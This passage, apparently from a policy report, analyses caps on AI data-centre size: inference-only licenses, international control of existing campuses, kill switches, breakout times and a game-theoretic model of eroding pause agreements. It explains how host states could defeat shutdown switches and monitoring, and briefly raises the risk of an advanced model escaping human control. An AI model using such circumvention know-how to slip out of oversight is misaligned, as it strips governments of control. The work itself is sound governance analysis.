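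*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects to this kind of monitoring. If much of the economy comes to depend on AI, a government with access to the traffic could read almost anything that matters. According to the critique, Plan A would reserve only 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide for consumer services that firmly guarantee not to keep users' data, and has no strong mechanism to make governments respect the guarantee. One of the plan's authors replied that the plan would still work with a much larger protected share, and that the alternatives carry greater risks of surveillance.

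Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* adds that the rules concern expensive AI chips, not phones or laptops. This answers the fear that personal devices would need licenses, but not the concern about monitoring the requests people send from those devices to a data center. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* is more relevant to that concern. It proposes examining random samples of records on machines with no outside connection, which would limit what inspectors could take away. This method suits checking whether the declared model ran, but to search for covert AI research, inspectors would have to examine the content of many more requests.

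Any rule for large sites also has a limited effect on new ideas. In a discussion of the plan with the AI Futures Project, one commenter argued that researchers would probably publish a method efficient enough to make huge data centers unnecessary. Others replied that the plan tries to slow such progress, and that most improvements in training methods depend on large-scale computing. If they are right, restricting the largest sites also slows the search for better methods. An inference-only rule contributes to this by ending large experiments at the campus, but it contributes less if the campus's models design more efficient small models for other sites.

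### Converting a chemical weapons plant

The Chemical Weapons Convention required states to destroy their chemical weapons production facilities, but allowed them to convert some to peaceful use under inspection. This preserved useful industrial equipment, much as an inference-only rule would preserve accelerators.

The comparison with a converted chemical plant is weaker for the product. Inspectors at the plant can take samples and test them for banned substances, and a shipment of fertilizer doesn't help anyone make a nerve agent. The same answer from a model may be an ordinary service to one customer and a step in AI research for another, and nothing in the text shows which.

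Conversion is also a stronger safeguard if reversing it requires physical work. A campus that kept its network intact could resume training almost at once, much as Iran restarted the idle centrifuges at Fordow. The license should therefore require the owner, before the exemption begins, to remove the back-end switches and cables from the site rather than just disconnect them, and to install sealed limiters on every rack.

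## The case for placing large sites under international control

An inference-only license lasts only as long as the host government wants it to. A legislature can repeal the rule, and a government can exempt itself and use the campus to train a model for itself. Other countries have reason to worry about this, since the five largest operating sites are all in the United States. International control would give people outside the host state some authority over a campus, so neither the owner nor the host could change its use alone.

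A cap makes international control more pressing because it increases the value of the sites it exempts. If every other facility has to stay below 100,000 H100-equivalents, whoever controls a campus of a million has an advantage that nobody else may legally match. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) compare four paths for AI governance. They rate a project run by the US government alone as high-risk for war, for loss of control over AI, and for locking in a harmful regime. They rate private development under light regulation as better on war and lock-in but worse on misuse. These ratings are their own judgments, and they favor an international halt over a shared project.

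Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) tentatively favors a project shared by several governments. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful human work more cheaply than people can.) The main reason is that the governments would restrain one another, which would make it harder for any of them to use AI to establish a dictatorship. A joint project with a monopoly would also be freer to slow down at dangerous moments. The drawbacks include more bureaucracy and more people who could leak secrets.

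Another argument for international control is that it would make violations easier to detect. The Acheson-Lilienthal report to the US State Department, formally *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), argued that it is far easier to find an operation that should not exist than to find misuse of a lawful one. If one international body ran every site above the cap, any other site above it would be a violation, whatever its accelerators were doing.

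### Title, operation, approval and output

A government that accepts international control still has to decide which of four things to hand over: title (ownership of the land, buildings and accelerators), operation (the daily running of the campus), approval (the right to refuse a workload) or output, which can mean computing time, access to finished models or profits. The table applies each separately to the example campus, assuming it stays in the host country. The entries are inferences from proposals for new projects and from nuclear precedents.

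| What becomes international | Who holds the power switch | Who staffs the site | What the host gets by seizing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | The operator, under its contract | The operator's employees | A working campus, and a claim for damages from the foreign owners |
| Operation | The international site manager | International managers and local technicians | The hardware, without the managers or their passwords |
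| Approval of workloads | The owner, with a second switch for the international body | The owner's employees and resident inspectors | The hardware and trained staff, once they bypass the approval system |
| Share of output | The owner | The owner's employees | A working campus, including the capacity promised to others |

An international company could buy the campus, after settling payment with the owner, and would then receive the income and choose the operator. Ownership would give the company limited protection, however, because the host country's courts define ownership and its police enforce it. A treaty could restrict the host's powers on the site, roughly as with an embassy. The National Academies list a 2007 German proposal for an extraterritorial uranium enrichment center. A campus with this status would still rely on the host for grid power, water and most of its workers.

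To take over operation, international managers would need control of the job scheduler, passwords, encryption keys and software updates. The electricians and cooling engineers would probably stay, because they know the plant. The Acheson-Lilienthal report recommended recruiting from many countries and predicted that a body that developed the technology would attract better people than one that only policed it. The same is probably true of AI, because some engineers who would turn down inspection work might agree to run the world's largest campus.

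Under an approval rule, the owner would still control everything except the decision to start a large job. The scheduler would accept such a job only with the international body's digital signature, and inspectors would check that nobody had installed a second scheduler. Forethought's draft treaty requires approval for training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP. The example campus could perform that much computation in about 29 days, while a site at the cap would need nearly ten months, so the threshold would mainly affect exempt campuses. But it would let them train for four weeks without approval, which is too long if the aim is to offset the advantage of their size.

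The easiest thing for the host country to give away is a share of the campus's output. Other countries might receive 300,000 of the campus's million H100-equivalents as remote computing time, but the host could still use the other 700,000 however it liked. Sharing output is more useful when combined with international operation. Under the 1946 report, an international authority would run the dangerous reactors and hand over their electricity at the bus bar, the point where power leaves the plant. The host nation would decide how to distribute it. An international body could likewise run the data halls and deliver a model's answers at the campus gateway, while private companies set prices and dealt with customers.

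### Who can switch the campus off

Under Forethought's proposal for a multinational AGI project, the leaders of all nine founding countries would have access to kill switches for the project's data centers. This is meant to stop the United States from taking sole control of the data centers after the project has built AGI. Any one country could shut down a data center, but decrypting a model's parameters would require six of the nine.

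Giving every member a switch also creates a risk of needless shutdowns. If each of the nine members had a 2% chance each year of using it without good reason, the campus would have about a 17% chance each year of losing power that way. One remedy would be to let any member stop the campus for 48 hours but require a majority to keep it off for longer.

A bigger difficulty is that the host controls the site where the switch is installed. Its engineers can cut the cable that carries a shutdown signal, so the campus should instead need a regular signal to keep running. Even then, the host's electricians could eventually wire around the breakers. A lock inside each accelerator would be much harder to bypass. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* mentions one such proposal, a "Global Compute Pause Button" that relies on chip registries, FLOP caps and offline licensing, but finds that the technical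 mechanisms behind international proposals of this kind are not yet good enough for governments to rely on. At an existing campus, a foreign-held switch would therefore delay the host only until the rewiring was done.

### Proposals for joint AI projects

Most plans for international AI development start with a new institution and barely address the campuses companies already own. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose a single secure facility with a monopoly on advanced AI. A global moratorium would forbid everyone else to train models above a certain threshold (they suggest 10²⁴ FLOP). They think auditing a finished model is too late, because dangerous abilities could appear during training, and that someone must be able to abort the run. *Taking control* (2023) pairs the consortium with a global cap on computing, so that its researchers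 would not have to race anyone.

Hausenloy and colleagues cite CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, as an example of countries concentrating scarce equipment in one place. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* cites a 2024 news report that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, had signaled support for a €100 billion "CERN for AI". But governments built CERN for research, so it is a poor guide to taking over a commercial campus with tenants and lenders. MAGIC's facility would also have to be in a neutral country, such as Singapore. That would exclude all five of the largest operating sites, unless the consortium used the proposal's looser variant, a network of fewer than ten laboratories.

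Intelsat is a better commercial precedent. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States and its allies founded the organization in 1964 to own and manage a global system of communications satellites. Members invested capital, paid for what they used and received a return. COMSAT, an American company, managed the system and hired other companies to develop the technology. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes, but fourteen kinds of important decision also needed 12.5% from other members.

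Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI" would give the United States 52% of the votes and place half of the project's computing capacity there. Major decisions, such as deploying a model or releasing its parameters, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. The list of major decisions does not include approving individual training runs, so the United States could apparently approve a run on its own soil with its own votes. It may not join without that power. For a campus above the cap, however, outsiders need a say in training more than in any other decision, so the list would have to include training runs.

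The project Forethought proposes would hire existing AI companies, so their campuses could become part of it, but Forethought sets no terms for converting them. Intelsat offers no precedent for this, because its satellites were new and in orbit, where no member's police could seize them.

The Scher draft covers existing sites and leaves large data centers in private hands under inspection. It puts an Executive Council in charge of the agreement, with the United States and China as its only initial members. This internationalizes approval but not title or operation. Plan A's foreign auditors would have a similar role. But Scher and colleagues reject a joint project to build superintelligence because they think nobody yet knows how to make such a system safe, whoever owns it.

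### The plans of 1946

The United States once offered to put its most dangerous nuclear plants under international ownership. Under the Acheson-Lilienthal report, an Atomic Development Authority would have owned the world's uranium and thorium, along with plants such as Hanford and Oak Ridge, which made the explosive material for American bombs. Countries and companies could have run safer reactors under license. The report warned against giving the Authority exclusive control of any task unless security required it.

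Under the Acheson-Lilienthal plan, the existing atomic plants would have passed to international control in stages but stayed where they were. The report pointed out to American readers that if the plan broke down during the transition, the United States would be "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons". An American president could say the same today about a campus in Texas. This advantage makes the host country willing to sign, but it also gives other countries a reason to hesitate.

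*The Baruch Plan* (1946), which Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations on June 14, 1946, called for an international Authority with "managerial control or ownership" of all dangerous atomic activities. The Authority could therefore run a plant without owning it. It would have to manage any plant capable of dangerous use, much as a facility cap could trigger international operation of AI campuses above a certain size. Baruch also wanted penalties for seizing the Authority's plants, with no veto to protect the offender. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the control system was working.

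The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order. Its counterproposal was to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones first, according to Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow. Soviet officials also objected that the United States would have a reliable voting majority, making the Authority an "international trust dominated by the United States", according to a parliamentary paper held by the National Library of New Zealand. Ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then prevented its adoption.

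The Baruch Plan might have failed even if it had been better drafted. Stalin had launched a crash program to build a bomb in August 1945, and Andrei Gromyko, who negotiated for the Soviet side, said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. The plan's failure is therefore weak evidence against international ownership as such. But it does suggest that an AI agreement would first have to settle why China should admit inspectors while the largest campuses were still on American soil, and whether China could ever outvote the United States and its allies.

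### Converting a plant that already exists

Nuclear experts returned to the question after Iran's secret enrichment work was exposed. The IAEA's *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2005), written by experts serving in a personal capacity, distinguished three types of arrangement. Type I guarantees supply without changing who owns the plants, Type II converts existing national plants into multinational ones, and Type III builds new joint plants.

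Type II is the model that would apply to an existing campus. The experts considered it for plants that reprocess spent nuclear fuel to recover plutonium. A new international entity would own and manage the plant and compete with others for customers. This would pool expertise from several countries but also spread sensitive know-how. Apart from two in Japan, all the existing plants were in countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognized as nuclear-weapon states or that had never joined the treaty. Conversion would have had to start with some of the states that outsiders could least easily restrain, and converting American AI campuses would present the same difficulty.

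The experts thought that two European enrichment companies showed that multinational ownership could work. One of them, Urenco, was established by a treaty between Britain, Germany and the Netherlands. Commercial managers run the business, and a joint committee of the three governments oversees them. The experts thought that strict oversight of technology and staff, along with the division of expertise between countries, made it extremely difficult for one country to break away. A campus might divide control similarly, with staff from one country controlling the scheduler and staff from another controlling the encryption keys. Urenco's safeguards did not stop A. Q. Khan, who worked for a Dutch subcontractor, from taking centrifuge designs to Pakistan in the 1970s.

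Eurodif, the other company, enriched uranium only in France and sent the product to the countries that had helped pay for it, so those countries received fuel without learning how to make it. This would be a simple way to share a campus, but it places no limit on the host, which in Eurodif's case already had nuclear weapons.

Russia applied a similar model to an existing plant at Angarsk, in Siberia. Its *Communication received from the Resident Representative of the Russian Federation* (2007), which the IAEA circulated, describes a joint-stock company on the site that would give its members dividends and guaranteed access to enrichment. A joint committee would advise, and Russia would not share the technology. Kazakhstan joined under a May 2007 agreement, according to World Nuclear News' *International enrichment centre agreement signed* (2007). World Nuclear News' *Ukraine readies for International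 Enrichment Centre* reported that Ukraine was to hold 10% and Russia was to keep a controlling 51%.

The international company did not take over the plant. PIR Center's *International Uranium Enrichment Centre in Angarsk and International Assurances of Supply* (2022) explains that the center would at first have no enrichment capacity of its own and would order from the plant next door. The plant might later exchange some capacity for shares in the center. Russia also agreed to store 120 tons of uranium, enough to load two reactors, at Angarsk under IAEA seal, according to The Moscow Times.

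An AI company could copy this arrangement quickly. Foreign governments would buy shares in a firm that reserved computing time on the campus, and nobody would have to transfer a building or an accelerator. This would be a good way to reassure countries that depend on foreign AI, but it would not prevent a forbidden training run, because the host would still operate the campus and control the votes. The sealed uranium also has no good equivalent, because uranium can be stored until someone needs it, while reserved computing time is lost if nobody uses it.

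### Seizure by the host

The IAEA's experts described how a host could break out of a multinational arrangement by expelling the foreign staff, leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty and running the plant without international control. At an AI campus, the host's police would escort the managers to the gate while its technicians reset the passwords and reloaded the software. International guards could not stop this. According to the Acheson-Lilienthal report, a United Nations force at a plant could be little more than a token against the nation around it.

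The report relied instead on having the Authority spread its plants among countries, so that if one nation seized those on its territory, others could take over similar plants on theirs. Balancing today's largest AI sites in this way would require much construction. To put half the capacity of the five largest outside the United States, their owners would have to move about 2.4 million H100-equivalents abroad, or other countries would have to add about 4.85 million of their own.

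Distributing large campuses evenly among countries also solves only part of the problem. It reassures a country that fears domination by the host, because that country would have a campus of its own to fall back on. But a second seized campus increases the risk of an advanced model escaping human control, since two governments may then race to train such a model. For people mainly concerned about loss of control, having fewer large campuses would be safer than distributing them evenly.

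The plans of 1946 also depended on having time to respond. The Acheson-Lilienthal report expected that, after a seizure, it would take a year or more to build enough bombs to affect a war. Baruch thought a single bomb might take 12 months, or less with secret preparation. The example campus could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about three days, so the arrangement would have to slow the host down without waiting for a diplomatic response. Managers could keep approved models encrypted when not in use, store the keys abroad, and remove the back-end network wherever the permitted work doesn't need it.

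Foreign governments would have some leverage after a seizure. Forethought's proposal includes the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany as founding members because they are essential to the supply of advanced chips. They could refuse to supply a host that had expelled the international staff, and the campus would lose computing capacity as its accelerators wore out. That threat might deter a government that plans years ahead but would do little to deter one that needs the campus for only a month.

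International control makes a violation easier to recognize. A company that breaches a domestic license can claim a misunderstanding, and its government can take its side, but a government that expels the foreign managers of a campus can't use that excuse. Expelling them would certainly be the kind of "clear, simple, and vivid" danger signal on which the 1946 report placed great value.

### Leaks, delays and the power of the new body

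Admitting more countries to a campus increases the number of people who could steal a model. In the forum discussion of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, one commenter thought that preventing the technology from spreading out of a multilateral project would be hard, if not impossible, and that this alone might make such a project undesirable. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that broad membership conflicts with security, so they would let many countries join the moratorium but only a few take part in the most sensitive research.

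Forethought proposes encrypting each model's parameters and dividing them among the founding members. This protects a stored model better than a running one, because accelerators normally need the parameters in usable form. A host that seized a single working rack might therefore get the whole model. Members who only want to use a model could receive its answers over a network instead of a copy, as Eurodif's partners received enriched uranium instead of the enrichment technology.

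Slow decisions are a more manageable problem. Intelsat achieved global coverage within five years of its founding, and its members made most decisions unanimously. If members had not agreed after 60 days on some matters, including budgets and launches, the extra votes needed fell from 12.5% to 8.5%, which kept the Europeans from blocking a decision indefinitely. However, Intelsat's permanent rules took four years to negotiate and bring into force. A campus could not wait even 60 days for each job, so the international body would have to approve classes of work, such as serving a registered model, in advance and vote only on large training runs and unfamiliar cases.

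The concentration of power is harder to deal with. A body that ran every site above the cap would control more computing power than any company could lawfully assemble in one place, and everyone else would have given up the means to compete with it. Forethought lists this among its main hesitations about a joint project. The Acheson-Lilienthal report proposed a separate UN organ to oversee the Authority, with powers like those of congressional budget and investigative committees. Such oversight would help only if the overseers could get accurate information and were willing to cut off funding.

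Dividing the four kinds of control among different parties would be a stronger check. In a first agreement, governments could give an international body the power to approve training runs and a second power switch, while the current owner kept title and ran the site day to day. Other members could be offered a share of the output as a reason to join. The body could then refuse a training run but not start one. It would also avoid the cost of buying the campus, since owning it would do little to prevent a seizure. Full international operation would make more sense at a site whose owner had already broken the rules, or whose host country needed to convince a rival that it was not preparing to break them.

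## How long a return to forbidden training would take

An owner or a host government could reverse any of the five treatments, given enough time. The breakout time says how much. It has two parts, because the operator must first restore whatever the treatment took away and then carry out the forbidden run:

breakout time = restoration time + FLOP in the run ÷ usable FLOP per second.

The usable rate is the number of H100-equivalents that can work together, times each one's peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP a second, times the share of that peak they reach (40% in the worked example). At that share, the whole campus performs about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP a second. A training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 500 times the limit in the Scher draft, would take about 15 days on the whole campus or 146 days in one hall.

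These figures matter only in comparison with the time others need to detect the run and respond. They could respond by stopping the run, through a power cut, sanctions or force, or by restarting a rival program to avoid falling behind. American negotiators wanted a year's warning in Iran's case. The draft by Scher and colleagues suggests how fast a formal procedure for AI might be. A country that receives a complaint has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain itself. If the Executive Council then orders a challenge inspection, the country must admit the inspectors within 24 hours. Even if the council decides instantly, this process can take six days, during which the campus could perform 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, two-fifths of the larger run. Resident inspectors would probably notice sooner, but someone would still have to act on their report.

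### The five treatments compared

There seem to be no published measurements of how long it takes to reconnect halls or reinstall racks on this scale, so the restoration times in the table are assumptions. For a split campus, the low figure is for an operator that has switches and cables stored nearby, and the high figure is for one that has to order them. Reinstalling 5,000 racks in five weeks would match the pace at which Iran removed its centrifuges, while sixteen weeks allows time for testing and repairs.

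There is some evidence on how long it would take to replace destroyed accelerators. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, cites Epoch AI's figures for building a whole new site, which are about four months for the fastest frontier site so far and 12 months for the fastest planned gigawatt site. A downsized campus might still have its buildings, which would save time, but a country that had just broken an agreement might find nobody willing to sell it 360,000 accelerators.

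| Treatment | Assumed restoration time | Breakout for 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Breakout for 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra monitoring | None | 15 days | 42 minutes |
| Split into halls | 2 to 12 weeks | 29 to 99 days | 7 hours, on one hall |
| Removal, accelerators stored on site | 5 to 16 weeks | 50 to 127 days | 7 hours, on the remaining hall |
| Removal, accelerators destroyed | 4 to 12 months | 136 to 146 days | 7 hours, on the remaining hall |
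| Inference only, network in place | None | 15 days | 42 minutes |
| Inference only, network removed | 5 to 16 weeks | 50 to 127 days | 3 to 9 days, on 100 reconnected racks |
| International control | 1 to 14 days | 16 to 29 days | 1 to 14 days |

At 8-bit precision, the training itself could take half as long. The figures for a split campus also assume that the halls can't train together over the slow links left between them. If they can, the operator wouldn't need to restore anything before training.

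Destroying the accelerators would add only nine days to about three months to this run, compared with storing them on site. The run would take at most 146 days, because the remaining hall could complete it alone in that time, however long the replacements took to arrive. Destruction would add more time to a larger run, which a single hall could not finish in any useful time.

International control provides only a short delay. The table uses an assumed takeover time of one to 14 days, after which the host would control the full campus. Other governments would notice a seizure immediately, but that helps only if they can respond within a few weeks. Also removing the back-end network would lengthen the delay to that of the inference-only option.

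### When the cap makes a difference

The cap does little to slow the smaller run. A hall that complies with it could pass 10²⁴ FLOP within a working day, well before the 36-hour deadline for acknowledging a complaint. The draft's limit on further training of existing models is lower, at 10²³ FLOP, and the hall would reach it in 42 minutes. To make a run of 10²⁴ FLOP take 30 days, lawmakers would have to set the cap at about 1,000 H100-equivalents instead of 100,000.

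Removing the network at the large campus would delay a return to forbidden training by a few days, but this helps little if lawful sites nearby can do the same run in seven hours.

If detecting and stopping a run takes 30 days, a hall can perform about 10²⁶ FLOP in that time and the campus about 10²⁷. The cap changes the outcome only for dangerous runs between these two sizes, because both could finish a smaller run before anyone stopped them and neither could finish a larger one. With a response time of seven days, the range is 2.4 × 10²⁵ to 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It always spans a factor of ten because the campus is ten times the cap.

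Anyone who defends a cap of 100,000 must believe that only a very large training run would be dangerous and that governments could respond within weeks. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because, they say, nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous capabilities. If they are right to be so cautious, inspectors' ability to prevent forbidden runs at sites of every size matters more than what happens to a few large campuses.

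### A country's whole stock of chips

A government that abandons an agreement can commandeer all the hardware in the country, whereas a company may have only one large campus. The five largest American sites hold about 4.85 million H100-equivalents. The largest, Colossus 2, could complete the run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP alone in about ten days. All five together would need three days if they lost no efficiency.

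If the government spread the same hardware over 49 sites at the cap, a single site would need 146 days. All 49 training together would still need only three days at full efficiency, or about 30 days at a tenth of it. Dispersal therefore lengthens the national breakout time only to the extent that the sites cannot train together efficiently. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP wouldn't require joint training, because each site could complete one alone in seven hours.

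Destroying the 900,000 H100-equivalents at one campus would remove less than a fifth of what the five largest American sites hold, and an even smaller share of the national stock. A government that wants to reassure a rival therefore has to limit its total stock of chips. The draft by Scher and colleagues would let the Executive Council cap annual chip production so that no country could stockpile chips and then leave. It also treats chip-making equipment more strictly than chips, because a chip lasts only a few years while a factory keeps producing them.

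States can also agree to give notice before they withdraw. The Scher draft requires a departing country to give 12 months' notice and to hand over or disable its large clusters during that time. Finke recommends four months, for a different purpose. In the case Finke treats as representative, a country outside the agreement acquires enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data center. Members need to be out of the agreement before that data center is finished, so the notice period should not exceed the fastest construction time.

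Four months would be fairly short by treaty standards, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements. The New START nuclear treaty required three months' notice of withdrawal, and the Washington Naval Treaty required two years' notice.

A longer notice period gives more protection to the countries that stay and less to the one that leaves. A notice period of any length delays only a country that chooses to give notice. If that country kept the example campus intact until the period expired, it could complete the larger run 15 days later.

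### How a pause runs down its own clock

The calculations so far treat the stock of chips as fixed. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, considers two countries that stop improving their AI but keep adding hardware. Gan finds that the later a secret program starts, the faster it proceeds, so the time each country has to react shrinks even though the visible gap between them stays the same.

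The model has a leader and a follower that starts six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, meaning ideas that spread from the leader. If the leader halts and the follower keeps going at a constant research speed, then

catch-up time = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a),

where G is the gap in capability, a is the speed of the follower's own research, and δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. Diffusion slows as the gap narrows, because the follower has less left to copy. Catching a halted leader therefore takes longer than the six-month lag suggests.

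In the full model, where research speeds up as AI improves, the follower needs 12.0 months to catch up. Gan took this catch-up time and the lag as inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and fitted the other values to them. The fit implies that diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's progress at the start.

The 12-month catch-up time shrinks as the pause lengthens. Gan assumes that computing capacity doubles every six months and that research capacity grows with its square root, and so doubles every year. Under these assumptions, a follower that breaks the pause after 12 months catches up in 8.6 months, and one that breaks it after 24 months catches up in 5.7.

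Gan then asks whether both countries would keep an agreement under these conditions. Gan assigns a country 2.5 units of value for mutual restraint, 1.0 for an open race, 3.2 for a secret advance that the rival fails to answer, and 0.6 for waiting while the rival advances. Monitoring exposes secret advances at random times, at an average rate of m findings a month. If the response window is w months, the chance of a timely finding is 1 − e^(−mw). A country caught in time gets 1.0, the same as in an open race.

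Compared with an open race, successful cheating gains a country 2.2 units and restraint gains it 1.5. To deter cheating, the number of findings per month, m, must therefore be at least ln(2.2/1.5) ÷ w, or 0.383 ÷ w, where w is the window in months. Monitoring reduces each country's gain by 27m units, and neither will give up more than the 1.5 it gains from restraint, so m can be at most 0.056. Both limits can be met only while the window is at least 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time falls to that level 18.9 months into the pause. From then on, enough monitoring to deter cheating would take more from each country than it gains from the agreement.

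| Change to the model | Last month at which both countries would cooperate |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| A response takes two months to carry out | 10.9 |
| Computing capacity doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries carry out matching, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The leader would gain 55% of control in an open race, not 50% | 10.8 |
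| The countries are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
| The follower has the leader's computing capacity | Never |
| AI takes 36 months, not 18, to go from automating coding to surpassing top experts | 19.1 |

A deal between near equals is hardest when the follower has as much computing capacity as the leader. The follower is still six months behind, but it relies entirely on its own research, which doesn't slow as the gap closes. It catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12.0, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Halving the cost of monitoring would let such an agreement begin.

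The model's dates deserve little weight because Gan chose the payoffs for illustration and says no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. The model also leaves out false alarms, which the experiments on power monitoring suggest would be common at a large site. Under the much higher risks in the AI Futures Project's scenario, cooperation holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, it fails because a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather wait than respond to a violation.

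What counts as a breakout is open to dispute. In the model, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts after 36 months and still reaches the final milestone first. The model therefore applies only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself.

Deterrence in this model also doesn't require catching most cheating. At the start of the pause, the cheapest sufficient monitoring would have only a 32% chance of catching a secret advance in time. That is enough to make cheating unattractive to a government that weighs average outcomes, but 68% of attempts would succeed. By Gan's formula, cutting the success rate to 10% would take six times as much monitoring, more than three times what either country is willing to pay for. This deterrence is inadequate for anyone who thinks a single breakout could be fatal.

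The direction of the result is more robust. In every one of Gan's variations that began with a response window, the window was shorter after two years of pause. This counts against relying on a facility cap alone, because a country could keep adding sites under the cap and the window would keep shrinking. A freeze on total computing capacity would prevent that.

Restoration time would also help by delaying the secret program's start. If the follower's whole program had to wait for one month of restoration, the last date would move from month 18.9 to about month 22. This estimate is interpolated from Gan's figures. Restoration at a single campus would have a much smaller effect.

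### Better algorithms

Hardware growth shortens the training run, and better algorithms reduce the FLOP it needs. If the threefold yearly reduction mentioned earlier continued, a model that takes 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP today would take less time to train each year, even on unchanged hardware.

| Years from now | FLOP for the same capability | Whole campus | One hall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 15 days | 146 days |
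| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁶ | 5 days | 49 days |
| 2 | 5.6 × 10²⁵ | 39 hours | 16 days |
| 3 | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 13 hours | 5 days |

After about two years, one hall could do what the whole campus can do now, so the tenfold reduction in size would have no lasting benefit. To preserve the original 146 days, lawmakers would have to lower the cap to about 33,000 H100-equivalents after one year and 11,000 after two. Each reduction would put previously lawful sites above the cap and reopen the argument over existing campuses.

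Algorithms may also improve in sudden jumps, which are harder to plan for than steady progress. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. A similar advance would cut the time one hall needs from 146 days to 20, perhaps with little warning. In an emergency, their draft lets the head of its technical body lower the FLOP limits at once for up to 30 days, after which the Executive Council has to agree. The legislature would normally have to act to change a cap set in statute, so lawmakers who expect algorithms to improve should give a regulator a similar power or write a schedule of reductions into the law.

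Such estimates are quite uncertain, and algorithmic progress might slow if large experiments ended. But it would have to nearly stop for a fixed cap to remain as effective throughout a long exemption.

### Destroying hardware when a deal fails

Plan A, the proposed deal between the United States and China, allows computing capacity to grow while the deal lasts, partly so that developers can use safer but less efficient training methods. One of its authors estimates about a 50% chance that such a deal breaks down or seriously degrades within ten years. A central problem for the plan is therefore that the race could restart with far more hardware.

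Under the proposal, the new hardware would therefore go where both countries could arrange its destruction in advance. The United States would build its new data centers in Mongolia, which borders China, and China would build its own in Canada. Neither country could defend its sites against the other, but each could destroy them as it left, so the other would gain nothing by seizing them. Each would then rely on an agreed reserve of chips, set in proportion to the balance between them before the deal.

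The authors chose these locations because they think distant ones would be more dangerous. A country might keep a remote site, fight over it, or decide that destroying it wasn't worth the effort.

Scher and colleagues mention milder versions without adopting them. The United States and China could install switches in each other's clusters that can permanently shut the clusters down, or require new chips to carry locks that disable the chips unless several countries keep renewing a license. They could also place important sites in third countries, which could confiscate or destroy the hardware if the owner withdrew.

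These arrangements would do little about the example campus, because as an older site it would survive and its breakout time would still be 15 days. Extending the idea to existing campuses would mean asking a government to let a rival disable hardware in that government's territory, which is much harder to accept than a risk to a facility not yet built.

A government may well not carry out the destruction either, because the hardware would be most valuable to it on the day the deal failed. An owner that delayed for two weeks could finish a large training run first, and a rival that expected such a delay would have a reason to strike early. A false alarm could destroy tens of billions of dollars' worth of equipment. Mongolia and Canada might also object to hosting sites that their neighbors plan to see destroyed.

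At an existing campus, a reversible shutdown seems a better first step than permanent destruction. The power would go off if the monitoring signal stopped, and destruction would follow only if no explanation came within a fixed period. This gives up some certainty, but a mistake would do far less harm, and governments are more likely to use a penalty they can reverse.

### What to measure

A regulator could cheaply measure some of the uncertain inputs by having a crew reconnect two separated halls and reinstall 100 stored racks while inspectors time the work. The measured times would replace the assumed restoration times in the table and show which component causes the longest delay. If that component is the network switches, the rules should require owners to store them elsewhere or destroy them.

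A similar drill should measure response time from the first alarm to when the power goes off, without advance warning to the officials who have to make the decision. The political steps would probably take longer than the technical ones.

The chip registers in the Scher draft would supply most of the figures for the national stock of AI chips, and manufacturers' sales records would provide a check on them. Barnett and Scher list among their open research questions how long a country would need, from different starting positions, to make its own AI chips, build a data center or reach a particular level of capability. Answers to the first two would show how long destroying accelerators would delay a return to forbidden training.

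The most useful quantity to measure for Gan's model is the share of a follower's progress that comes from diffusion. The 81% figure follows from the assumed 12-month catch-up. Under the simpler constant-speed formula, the share rises from 58% to 94% as the raw lead shrinks from eight months to four. Researchers could estimate the share by tracing how quickly methods from leading laboratories appear in rivals' models.

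Algorithmic progress is measurable too, if a laboratory trains a model to the same test scores each year and records the FLOP it needed. The size of the dangerous run is the hardest input to estimate, because measuring it directly would mean training the model that the rules exist to prevent. Regulators can test models trained just below the limit and watch for abilities that appear earlier than expected. Until they have several years of results, a cap should be based on a cautiously low guess about that size. If the guess is low enough, a hall of 100,000 H100-equivalents is already too large.

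## Whether exemptions for existing plants end

The lower lawmakers set a cap, the more existing sites exceed it, and the more it matters how long an exemption lasts. Supporters of grandfathering describe it as a transition in which old equipment wears out, owners replace it with equipment that meets the new rule, and every site eventually complies. Critics expect owners to keep old equipment running for as long as the exemption makes that profitable. Nobody has yet had to end an exemption for an AI site, so the evidence comes from other fields. American coal plants are among the most closely studied cases.

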